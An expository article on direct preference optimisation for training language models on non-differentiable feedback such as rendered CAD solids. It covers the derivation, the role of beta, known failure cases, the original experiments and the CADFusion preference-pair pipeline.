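# Direct preference optimisation for training language models on non-differentiable feedback

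## Why training cannot pass through a renderer or a simulator

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs, with the better one in each pair labelled. It comes from work on human feedback, where people read two answers and choose one, but it also suits outputs that nobody can judge by reading. Code for a drawing has to be rendered before anyone sees the picture, and a mechanical design may have to be simulated. In such cases the label comes from an evaluator, meaning whatever judges an output after it has run. Most evaluators are non-differentiable, which means they have no usable gradient, so training cannot use the chain rule to propagate an error in the result back to the model's weights.

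Computer-aided design (CAD) is a good example of the difficulty. In *Ortho2CAD*, Joglekar, Regmi and Shimada (2026) train a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to read an engineering drawing of a part and write a program for it in CadQuery, a Python library. When the program runs, it calls a geometry kernel, which computes a solid that other software can draw as an image. A short program might sketch a rectangle of 40 by 20 millimetres, extrude it to a thickness of 5 millimetres and drill a hole through the middle.

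### Learning from reference programs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set it out, the probability of a whole output $y$ of $m$ tokens for a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

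$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which number about eight billion in the model that Joglekar and colleagues train. For each drawing, the model defines a probability distribution over programs. During training, this distribution is usually called the policy.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to reproduce example outputs. Each drawing $x$ in the dataset has a reference program $y$, and the loss is the negative log-probability of that program, $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. The gradient of this loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training software computes it by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to multiply rates of change from the loss back through each layer of the network. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction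 that lowers the loss. Every step is smooth arithmetic. The reference program is fixed data, so the model samples no tokens and no kernel runs.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that backpropagation is sufficient only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights.

### Where the gradient stops

An engineer cares about the solid, so it would be natural to score the solid and train on that score. A reward is a number that measures how good an output is for its prompt. Joglekar and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the generated and target solids share divided by the total volume they cover together. They set it to 0 when the code fails to run. If the target plate is 6 millimetres thick and the program produces one that is 5 millimetres thick, the IoU before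 the solids are rescaled is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Raising the reward by backpropagation would require four derivatives: the reward with respect to the solid, the solid with respect to the program, the program with respect to the token probabilities, and the token probabilities with respect to the weights. The two middle derivatives are unavailable, so the chain rule cannot be applied.

Sampling a token gives training no useful gradient. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "5" as the thickness and 0.30 to "6", and the random draw lands on "5". A tiny change in one weight moves 0.60 to 0.601. With the same random draw, the token is still "5", the solid is identical and the reward stays at 0.83, so the derivative is zero. A large enough change flips the token to "6", and the reward jumps to 1 with no slope to follow. Always choosing the most probable token does not help. *Emergence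 of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) notes that the derivative of this choice is zero everywhere except at the boundaries where the choice changes.

Running the program is the other obstacle. Program text cannot be changed by an infinitesimal amount, and one missing bracket can stop a program that made a good part from producing anything. Joglekar and colleagues state that code execution and solid generation are not differentiable, which is a little too strong for the kernel alone. In *Automatic Differentiation of the Open CASCADE Technology CAD System*, Banovic, Mykhaskiv and colleagues (2017) differentiated a full industrial kernel by replacing its real-number type, throughout the source code, with one that also carries derivatives. They obtained exact derivatives of a cooling duct's shape with respect to its continuous design parameters. The work was laborious, and any of the hundreds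 of places where the code converts real numbers to integers might break the chain rule. Still, some of the difficulty with kernels is a matter of engineering effort.

*Differentiable 3D CAD Programs for Bidirectional Editing* (Cascaval, Shalah and colleagues, 2021) presents a small CAD language in which every program has derivatives at every setting of its parameters. This requires a fixed topology, meaning that each operation must return the same number of vertices in the same order whatever its parameters, because a change in either is a discrete jump. Derivatives in such a language can therefore show that a hole in a plate should be wider, but not that the plate needs a second hole.

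Even a perfectly differentiable evaluator would not solve the sampling problem. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for SVG, a format that represents pictures as code. DiffVG, a differentiable renderer for SVG, passes gradients from the pixels back to the continuous parameters of the shapes. But a language model generates the code by sampling one discrete token at a time, and the gradients cannot pass back through that sampling to the model.

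### Many programs, one object

One response is to stay with supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require gradients to pass through the renderer or simulator. It teaches a model to write well-formed CAD code, and the methods below generally start from a model fine-tuned this way. Its weakness is that the loss compares the model's program with a reference program instead of comparing the objects they produce, which is how a user would judge the result.

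Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-CAD Generation Through Infusing Visual Feedback in Large Language Models*, write rendering as a function $r$ that takes a program $y$ to an object $o=r(y)$, and stress that it is many-to-one. For example, a program can make a block with holes by extruding a sketch that already contains the holes, or by making a plain block and cutting the holes in later steps. Both programs are correct, but a dataset will typically contain only one of them. Since the probabilities of all possible programs add up to 1, raising the probability of the recorded program takes probability away from others, including correct ones. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) calls this problem "program aliasing" and argues that a loss should not penalise a correct program for differing from the reference. Giannone, Doris and colleagues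 (2026), in *GIFT*, make the same criticism of fine-tuning for CAD.

The fine-tuning loss also does not reflect how serious a mistake is. A wrong digit in the position of a hole and an unusual but harmless variable name can raise it by the same amount, though only the wrong digit spoils the part. During fine-tuning, the model always continues a correct prefix from the dataset, but in use it continues its own text, including any errors. Example code to imitate is also often unavailable. Joglekar and colleagues observe that almost all CAD datasets contain the finished geometry without CadQuery code in a form suitable for fine-tuning.

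### What the evaluator-based methods try to maximise

Methods that do learn from the evaluator usually start from a fine-tuned model and keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then look for a policy that earns a high average reward without moving too far from that copy:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

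The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over programs that the policy writes. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If only two programs were possible, and the policy had moved from the reference model's probabilities of 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It grows very large if the policy gives high probability to programs that the reference model would almost never write. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rodriguez and colleagues include the penalty to keep the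 model from forgetting what it learned in fine-tuning. The penalty is common but not required, and Joglekar and colleagues train without it.

### Three other ways round the gap

A differentiable approximation replaces a step that blocks gradients with a smooth one. For sampling, the standard substitute is the Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the token scores and returns a blend, say 70% "5" and 30% "6", instead of a single token. A temperature setting controls how close the blend is to a single token, and the gradients tend to vanish as it gets closer. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) also describes a "straight-through" version that uses the single token in the forward computation and the blend's gradient in the backward computation, which biases the gradient. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applies this approach to language models, with a reward that is itself a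 neural network and can therefore take blended tokens as input. A Python interpreter cannot run a program whose thickness is 70% "5", and the straight-through version does not solve this, because the backward computation still needs a derivative of the reward with respect to the tokens.

A smooth substitute can also replace the evaluator. In *ICAD*, Garifullin, Mayorov and colleagues (2026) wrote a geometry kernel that represents a solid by a function of position, negative inside the solid and positive outside, with derivatives almost everywhere for every continuous parameter. They concede that it is less general and less precise than industrial kernels. Its gradients tune only the dimensions of a part, so a genetic algorithm has to find the structure by mutating and recombining candidate programs. *DreamCAD* (2026) avoids discrete structure by having the network produce the control points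 of curved surface patches, so that gradients flow from end to end. This largely sidesteps the task of a model meant to write ordinary CAD code, because the network outputs surface patches instead of code.

The policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning, leaves sampling and execution as they are and differentiates the average reward. The reward of one sampled program jumps as the weights change, but the average over all possible programs moves smoothly, since it is a sum of fixed rewards weighted by smooth probabilities. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

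$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient of expected reward equals the expectation of the product of the reward $R$ and the gradient of the log-probability, so it contains no derivative of $R$. Schulman and colleagues stress that this identity requires only the reward's values and holds for discontinuous rewards and discrete samples. The probabilities must vary continuously with the weights, and they do, because, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains, a distribution over separate categories has discrete outcomes but continuous parameters. In practice, one samples some programs, runs them, and multiplies each program's log-probability gradient by its score. Supervised fine-tuning computes the same log-probability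 gradient, so the update amounts to fine-tuning on the model's own programs with the scores as weights.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy, a drawback that *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) still lists. Researchers commonly reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward. Joglekar and colleagues sample eight programs per drawing and subtract the group's mean score. If four programs scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, for example, the mean would be 0.5 and the weights would be +0.4, +0.1, 0 and −0.5, so training would make the better programs likelier and the failed one less likely. If every program in the group fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that drawing. How serious the noise is for language models is debatable; Zeng and colleagues relay the view that it is milder there than in the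 settings for which researchers built the more cautious algorithms. The computational overhead is harder to dispute. Giannone and colleagues point out that CAD kernels run on CPUs while the model runs on GPUs, so data must move between them constantly during training.

Expert iteration does not need gradients from the evaluator. The idea goes back to *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), in which a slow tree search (the expert) finds good moves in the board game Hex and a fast neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the next search. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the same alternation. With a language model, the procedure can be as simple as sampling many programs, running them all, fine-tuning on the best and repeating. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats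 this as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward, with the negative examples removed. Removing them makes training stable because an objective that rewards lowering the probability of a bad output has no upper limit. The logarithm of a probability falls without end as the probability approaches zero. Expert iteration also eases the many-to-one problem. Giannone and colleagues add programs with an IoU of at least 0.9 and below 0.99 to the training set as further correct answers for the same image, however different their code is from the reference.

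Plain filtering discards the rejected programs, so the model doesn't learn which specific outputs to avoid. Giannone and colleagues recover some of the lost information by rendering near misses, with an IoU from 0.5 up to 0.9, as new input images and pairing them with the original correct code. DPO uses the rejected program directly, by raising the probability of the preferred program relative to it. Wang and colleagues adopted DPO for their CAD model because gradients from a loss on the rendered object could not reach the weights and they considered conventional reinforcement learning too expensive.

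## How DPO turns a reward into a comparison between outputs

DPO began as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in 2023 was the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe RLHF's two stages. First, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred output in each pair higher. A policy gradient method then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the policy can replace both stages. Their derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective and uses little more than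 the rules of logarithms.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose for now that the policy $\pi$ can be any probability distribution over outputs. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs, so it fits inside the same expectation as the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

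Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $R/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(R/\beta)$, everything then fits into one logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator, added up over all outputs, does not come to 1. Its sum, usually called the partition function, is

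$$Z(x)=\sum_y \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work for it.

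Suppose a model can write only three programs for a drawing. The reference model gives program A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, and the evaluator scores them 0, 1 and 2. With beta equal to 1, we find the optimum by multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its score, then dividing by the total, $Z$. The products are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, so $Z$ is 2.793 and the optimal probabilities are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

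The average score rises from 0.70 to 1.35 at a KL divergence of 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. Writing C every time would raise the average score to 2, but the divergence would be log 5, or 1.61, so the objective would be only 0.39. Program B becomes slightly less likely even though its score of 1 is above the reference model's average, because its multiplier of 2.718 is slightly smaller than $Z$.

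With three programs, the formula gives the answer directly and no training is needed. This is impractical for real models. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a program is 300 tokens long, there are $10^{1500}$ possible programs, and computing $Z(x)$ exactly would mean scoring every one.

### From the optimum back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

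$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

So anyone who had the optimal policy could read the reward off it, up to a constant for each prompt. The same log-ratio exists for a policy still in training, and it is then called the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward is positive for outputs that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. At the optimum of the three-program example, the implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is log $Z$ = 1.03 below the true score, so the differences between programs are the same as in the true scores.

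Only the differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt matter. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. For example, scoring every program for a difficult drawing 0.3 lower would change neither. They also prove that each set of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward, provided the reference model gives every output some probability. Their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result.

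### Comparing two outputs

A preference pair consists of a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$ for the same prompt. To connect such pairs with rewards, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only testing can show whether an evaluator's verdicts follow this curve, and there is reason to doubt that a deterministic program's verdicts do.

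Now substitute the expression for the reward. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The sum over $10^{1500}$ programs has gone, and only the implicit rewards of the optimal policy, written $\hat r_{*}$, remain:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\hat r_{*}(x,y_w)-\hat r_{*}(x,y_l)\Big)$$

Nobody has $\pi^*$, so the last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and looks for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. Over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs, this means minimising

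$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)$$

The implicit reward for an output is beta times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of that output and the reference model's, so the loss can be computed from these two models and the preference labels. RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss, but uses scores from a separate network in place of the implicit rewards.

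One pair is enough to see the loss at work. Let beta be 0.1, and let the reference model give the preferred program a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.05. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, or 0.693. Every pair starts at this value. Suppose that training moves the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.04:

- The preferred program's implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.03/0.02), or 0.0405.
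- The rejected program's is 0.1 × log(0.04/0.05), or −0.0223.
- Their difference is 0.0629, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.0629)$, or about 0.662.

Whole programs have far smaller probabilities than these, but dividing all four numbers by a billion leaves the ratios and the loss unchanged.

The loss has fallen, yet the policy is still more likely to write the rejected program. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build their criticism of DPO on such cases. They rewrite the closed-form optimum for a pair as

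$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the worked pair the first term on the right is −0.92, so at a beta of 0.1 the optimum favours the better program only if its score is higher by more than 0.092. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only where the reward gap is large enough to reverse the reference model's ranking. That conclusion is stronger than the algebra supports, because the substitution above is valid whichever output $\pi^*$ favours. As they acknowledge, the optimum of the RLHF objective also favours the worse output when the gap is too small. They are right, however, that DPO measures improvement relative to the reference model, and that a falling loss does not guarantee that the model now writes the better output more often.

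### Where the evaluator enters

The reward $R$ appears in the derivation but not in the final loss. Before training, someone samples outputs for each prompt, runs them and uses an evaluator to score the results. If one CAD program for a plate produces a solid with an IoU of 0.83 and another produces one with an IoU of 1.00, the second program becomes $y_w$ and the first $y_l$. The evaluator only determines these labels, so a different evaluator could swap them without changing the formula for the loss.

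For each pair, training then needs the log-probabilities of both texts under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants. The policy's log-probabilities come from feeding it fixed text, as in supervised fine-tuning, so backpropagation can differentiate them. The renderer or simulator finishes running before the first update, so gradients don't have to pass through it.

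The preference label records which output scored higher, but not by how much. A pair with IoUs of 0.95 and 0.10 produces the same label as one with 0.83 and 0.82, and the standard DPO loss treats the two pairs alike. Similarly, scores of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same labels as scores of 0, 10 and 20.

A reward with no gradient does not make DPO necessary, because the policy gradient doesn't differentiate the reward either. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* lists black-box simulators and graphics engines among the systems the policy gradient can handle. Joglekar and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because CAD code is not differentiable, and Rodriguez and colleagues train their SVG model by policy gradient on a score computed from rendered images. Rafailov and colleagues themselves present reinforcement learning as the usual remedy for a non-differentiable objective.

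DPO trains without a reward model or a sampling loop. Zeng and colleagues point out that this frees the memory the reward network would take up and that the policy does not have to generate text between updates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common policy gradient method in RLHF at the time, also trains a critic, a network that estimates the reward to expect from a partly written output. DPO has no critic. It does use a reference model, but Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, recommends computing that model's log-probabilities once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by about half.

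Part of this advantage disappears when the evaluator is a renderer, simulator or checker, because the evaluator already returns a score and reinforcement learning needs no reward model. Zeng and colleagues describe systems that train on the results of test cases for code or answer checkers for mathematics. Methods that compare each output with the average of its group, as Joglekar and colleagues do, need no critic either. DPO's remaining advantage is that it avoids the sampling loop.

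How much time it takes to run the evaluator inside the training loop depends on the evaluator. For DPO, sampling four programs for each of 10,000 drawings requires 40,000 runs of the geometry kernel. These can happen in parallel before training, and the labels can be reused in any number of later experiments. A policy gradient method that samples eight programs per drawing and goes through the drawings three times needs 240,000 runs, and training has to wait for the results. This difference could decide which method to use if each run is a ten-minute simulation, but it probably won't if each run is a unit test that takes a hundredth of a second.

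### What the gradient does

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the log-probability of the preferred output up and that of the rejected output down. Each half of the bracket is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning computes for that output, with the sign reversed for the rejected one. Both halves act on the same weights, so the two probabilities can still move in the same direction.

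The factor in front of the bracket sets each pair's weight. It is 0.5 at the start. If the rejected output's implicit reward is higher by 3, the weight is 0.95, and if the preferred output's is higher by 3, it is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly, while pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. An appendix to Rafailov and colleagues' paper mistakenly swaps the two outputs inside the sigmoid, which would reverse the weighting. The formula in their main text is correct and matches Lambert's line-by-line derivation.

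Rafailov and colleagues consider the weight essential. They compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred outputs and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of likelihoods. In DPO, the weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, which makes the updates smaller.

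"Wrongly" here refers to the implicit reward, meaning the change since the start of training, and not to the policy's current preference. Every pair therefore begins with a weight of 0.5, whether or not the reference model orders it correctly. Yang and colleagues argue that badly ordered pairs can stay badly ordered, because the weight has already shrunk by the time the two outputs are about equally likely. In the worked pair, the weight drops only from 0.5 to 0.48 by the time the two probabilities are equal. The drop can be much larger for long programs. If the reference model favoured the rejected program by a factor of $e^{30}$, which is not extreme over several hundred tokens, the weight at a beta of 0.1 would be down to 0.05 when the two programs became equally likely.

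### The role of beta

The closed-form optimum shows the effect of beta directly. For the three programs above:

| Program | Score | Reference | Beta = 10 | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Average score | | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 2.00 |

A large beta leaves the policy almost unchanged, while a small one puts nearly all the probability on the best program. Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

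In the loss, beta determines how far the probabilities must move before a pair counts as settled. If a pair is settled when the model assigns the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the implicit rewards must differ by log 9, or about 2.2. At a beta of 0.1, the log-ratios must then differ by 22, so the odds of the preferred program against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If each program has 300 tokens, this requires raising the probability of each token in the preferred program, and lowering that of each token in the rejected one, by less than 4%.

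The label does not contain the scale of the evaluator's scores, so beta in DPO is not quite the coefficient of the original objective. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes beta as that coefficient divided by the annotators' noise scale, which measures how large a difference in reward must be before they reliably notice it. The usual formula sets the noise scale to 1. People who take labels from a simulator have no particular reason to expect that value, and in practice they choose beta by trial.

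Beta also multiplies the gradient, which complicates the trial. At the start of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in log-ratios has magnitude exactly $\beta/2$. Lowering beta therefore loosens the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model, but it also makes every update smaller. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter model on a preference dataset at several values of beta, using plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The initial gradients were proportional to beta to within about 2%. The policy ended furthest from the reference model at an intermediate beta of 0.002, where the KL divergence was 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at 0.01. At very small values of beta, the policy hardly moved.

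These settings are far below 0.1, and above the peak the model moved less as beta increased, as the usual account predicts. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which most people use for language models, rescale the gradients and hide much of the effect until beta is very small. The finding therefore matters mainly to anyone who keeps lowering beta and sees the model stop changing.

His other warning, which applies at any setting, is that losses from runs with different betas are not comparable, because the loss depends only on the product of beta and the difference in log-ratios. In the worked pair, the loss of 0.662 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of 1.9. At a beta of 0.01, the same loss would correspond to a factor of about 540.

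### Where the derivation stops being exact

The closed-form optimum assumes that the policy can be any distribution over outputs. A language model can't represent every distribution, since it has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and output. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the model can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of outputs appears in the data. DPO recovers the optimal policy if the model can express the true reward exactly, but this isn't guaranteed otherwise.

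Their example has three outputs with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single weight $\theta$ that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first output's probability therefore always lowers the second's. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third outputs, DPO increases $\theta$ to make the first more likely than the third, which also makes the best output less likely. At $\theta=0.5$, for instance, the average reward is 1.88. Noise does not explain the drop, because the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. RLHF with the true reward would avoid it, because RLHF maximises the average reward over all the policy's outputs.

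A model with one weight is an extreme case, and it is not known how often models with billions of weights have this problem. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO take different paths to the same optimum in the favourable case, with unlimited data, exact optimisation, and reward and policy models that are both expressive enough.

Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case that concerns the data instead of the model's flexibility. The reference model gives two outputs a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. In the only preference pair, the first output is preferred to the second. DPO can minimise its loss by removing all probability from the second output, and the loss is the same however much of that probability goes to the third. RLHF would keep the third at zero because the KL penalty for producing it is infinite. The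 closed-form optimum would also keep it at zero because it multiplies by the reference probability, but replacing $\pi^*$ with a freely trained $\pi_\theta$ drops that constraint for any output missing from the pairs. For program-writing models, this means DPO gives no direct control over kinds of code that nobody sampled and ran.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. None of the tasks required running the outputs, but the sentiment task is the closest to evaluator feedback because a program supplied the labels. The policy was GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. It had to continue a review in a positive tone from the first two to eight tokens. The fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and an existing sentiment classifier scored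 them. Each set of four continuations made six pairs, for a total of 150,000, and each pair was labelled by which continuation the classifier rated more positive.

Because the classifier also served as the true reward, they could measure how much reward each method obtained at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They made 22 training runs with different settings, including betas from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, and measured average reward and divergence every 100 steps. At every level of divergence, DPO earned more reward than the other methods, including PPO with a learned reward model and PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores.

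The second comparison is more surprising because DPO had only the order of each pair, while PPO had the scores themselves. Both methods aim at the same objective, so the gap must come from how well each one optimised it. The result is therefore evidence about PPO as it was implemented in 2023, on short texts with a small model, and later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO. The test also doesn't measure the effect of flaws in an evaluator, because the same classifier produced both the labels and the final scores.

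The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts as prompts, labels from people, and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to ones written by people about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. Both were sampled at temperature 0, where PPO did best; temperature controls how random the output is. At higher temperatures, PPO lost much of its quality and DPO lost less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

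A four-point lead is small when the judge's choices depend on the wording of its prompt. When GPT-4 compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, it chose DPO's 47% of the time with a simple prompt and 54% with one that also asked for concision. Human raters chose DPO's 58% of the time. They agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons, so GPT-4's 67% to 70% agreement with them was about as good as could be expected.

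The third task was dialogue, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and a public dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO roughly matched a procedure that uses much more compute, in which a model generates 128 replies to every question and a reward model picks the best. The researchers could not make a useful comparison with PPO, because they found no prompt or temperature at which a public PPO model outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning.

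Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were failing to reproduce RLHF with open models, and that it took until the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then brought it into common use. Most preference labels in DPO training now come from a strong language model instead of people, which is possible because the loss doesn't depend on who or what did the judging.

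## Building preference pairs from rendered designs

In 2025, Wang and colleagues published CADFusion, a CAD model trained with DPO. It turns a short description of a part into a CAD sequence, a list of drawing operations in text. Their paper has enough detail to follow a preference pair from the prompt to the weight update.

### From a description to a labelled pair

A CADFusion sequence alternates between sketches and extrusions. A sketch lists lines, arcs and circles with their coordinates. An extrusion gives the sketch depth to form a solid, then adds that solid to the part, cuts it from the part or keeps only the overlap between the two. The policy is Llama-3-8B, an open text-only model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

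Training starts with 40 passes of supervised fine-tuning. The dataset pairs 20,000 sequences from DeepCAD, a public collection, with descriptions, and 90% of the pairs are used for training and the rest for validation and testing. GPT-4o drafted each description from a picture of the part, and people then corrected it. After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 7.69 out of 10 with the judge that Wang and colleagues use for their results when trained on the corrected descriptions, but only 6.56 when trained on uncorrected ones. Expanding the uncorrected set to about 170,000 examples raised the score only to 6.60.

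Each round of visual feedback then builds a new set of preference pairs:

1. The policy writes five sequences for each of 1,000 descriptions.
2. CAD software runs each sequence and draws one picture of the solid.
3. LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, receives the picture and the description and returns a score from 0 to 10.
4. A filter removes sequences that failed to render or were of low quality.
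5. Of two remaining sequences for the same description, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred output and the other the rejected one.

The scoring prompt tells LLaVA-OneVision to act as "a harsh grader" of new designers' work. Before giving a score, the model must comment on whether the overall shape is correct, whether the design has the right number of components, especially circular holes, and whether the components are arranged naturally, without clustering or colliding. It must ignore texture, smoothness and colour.

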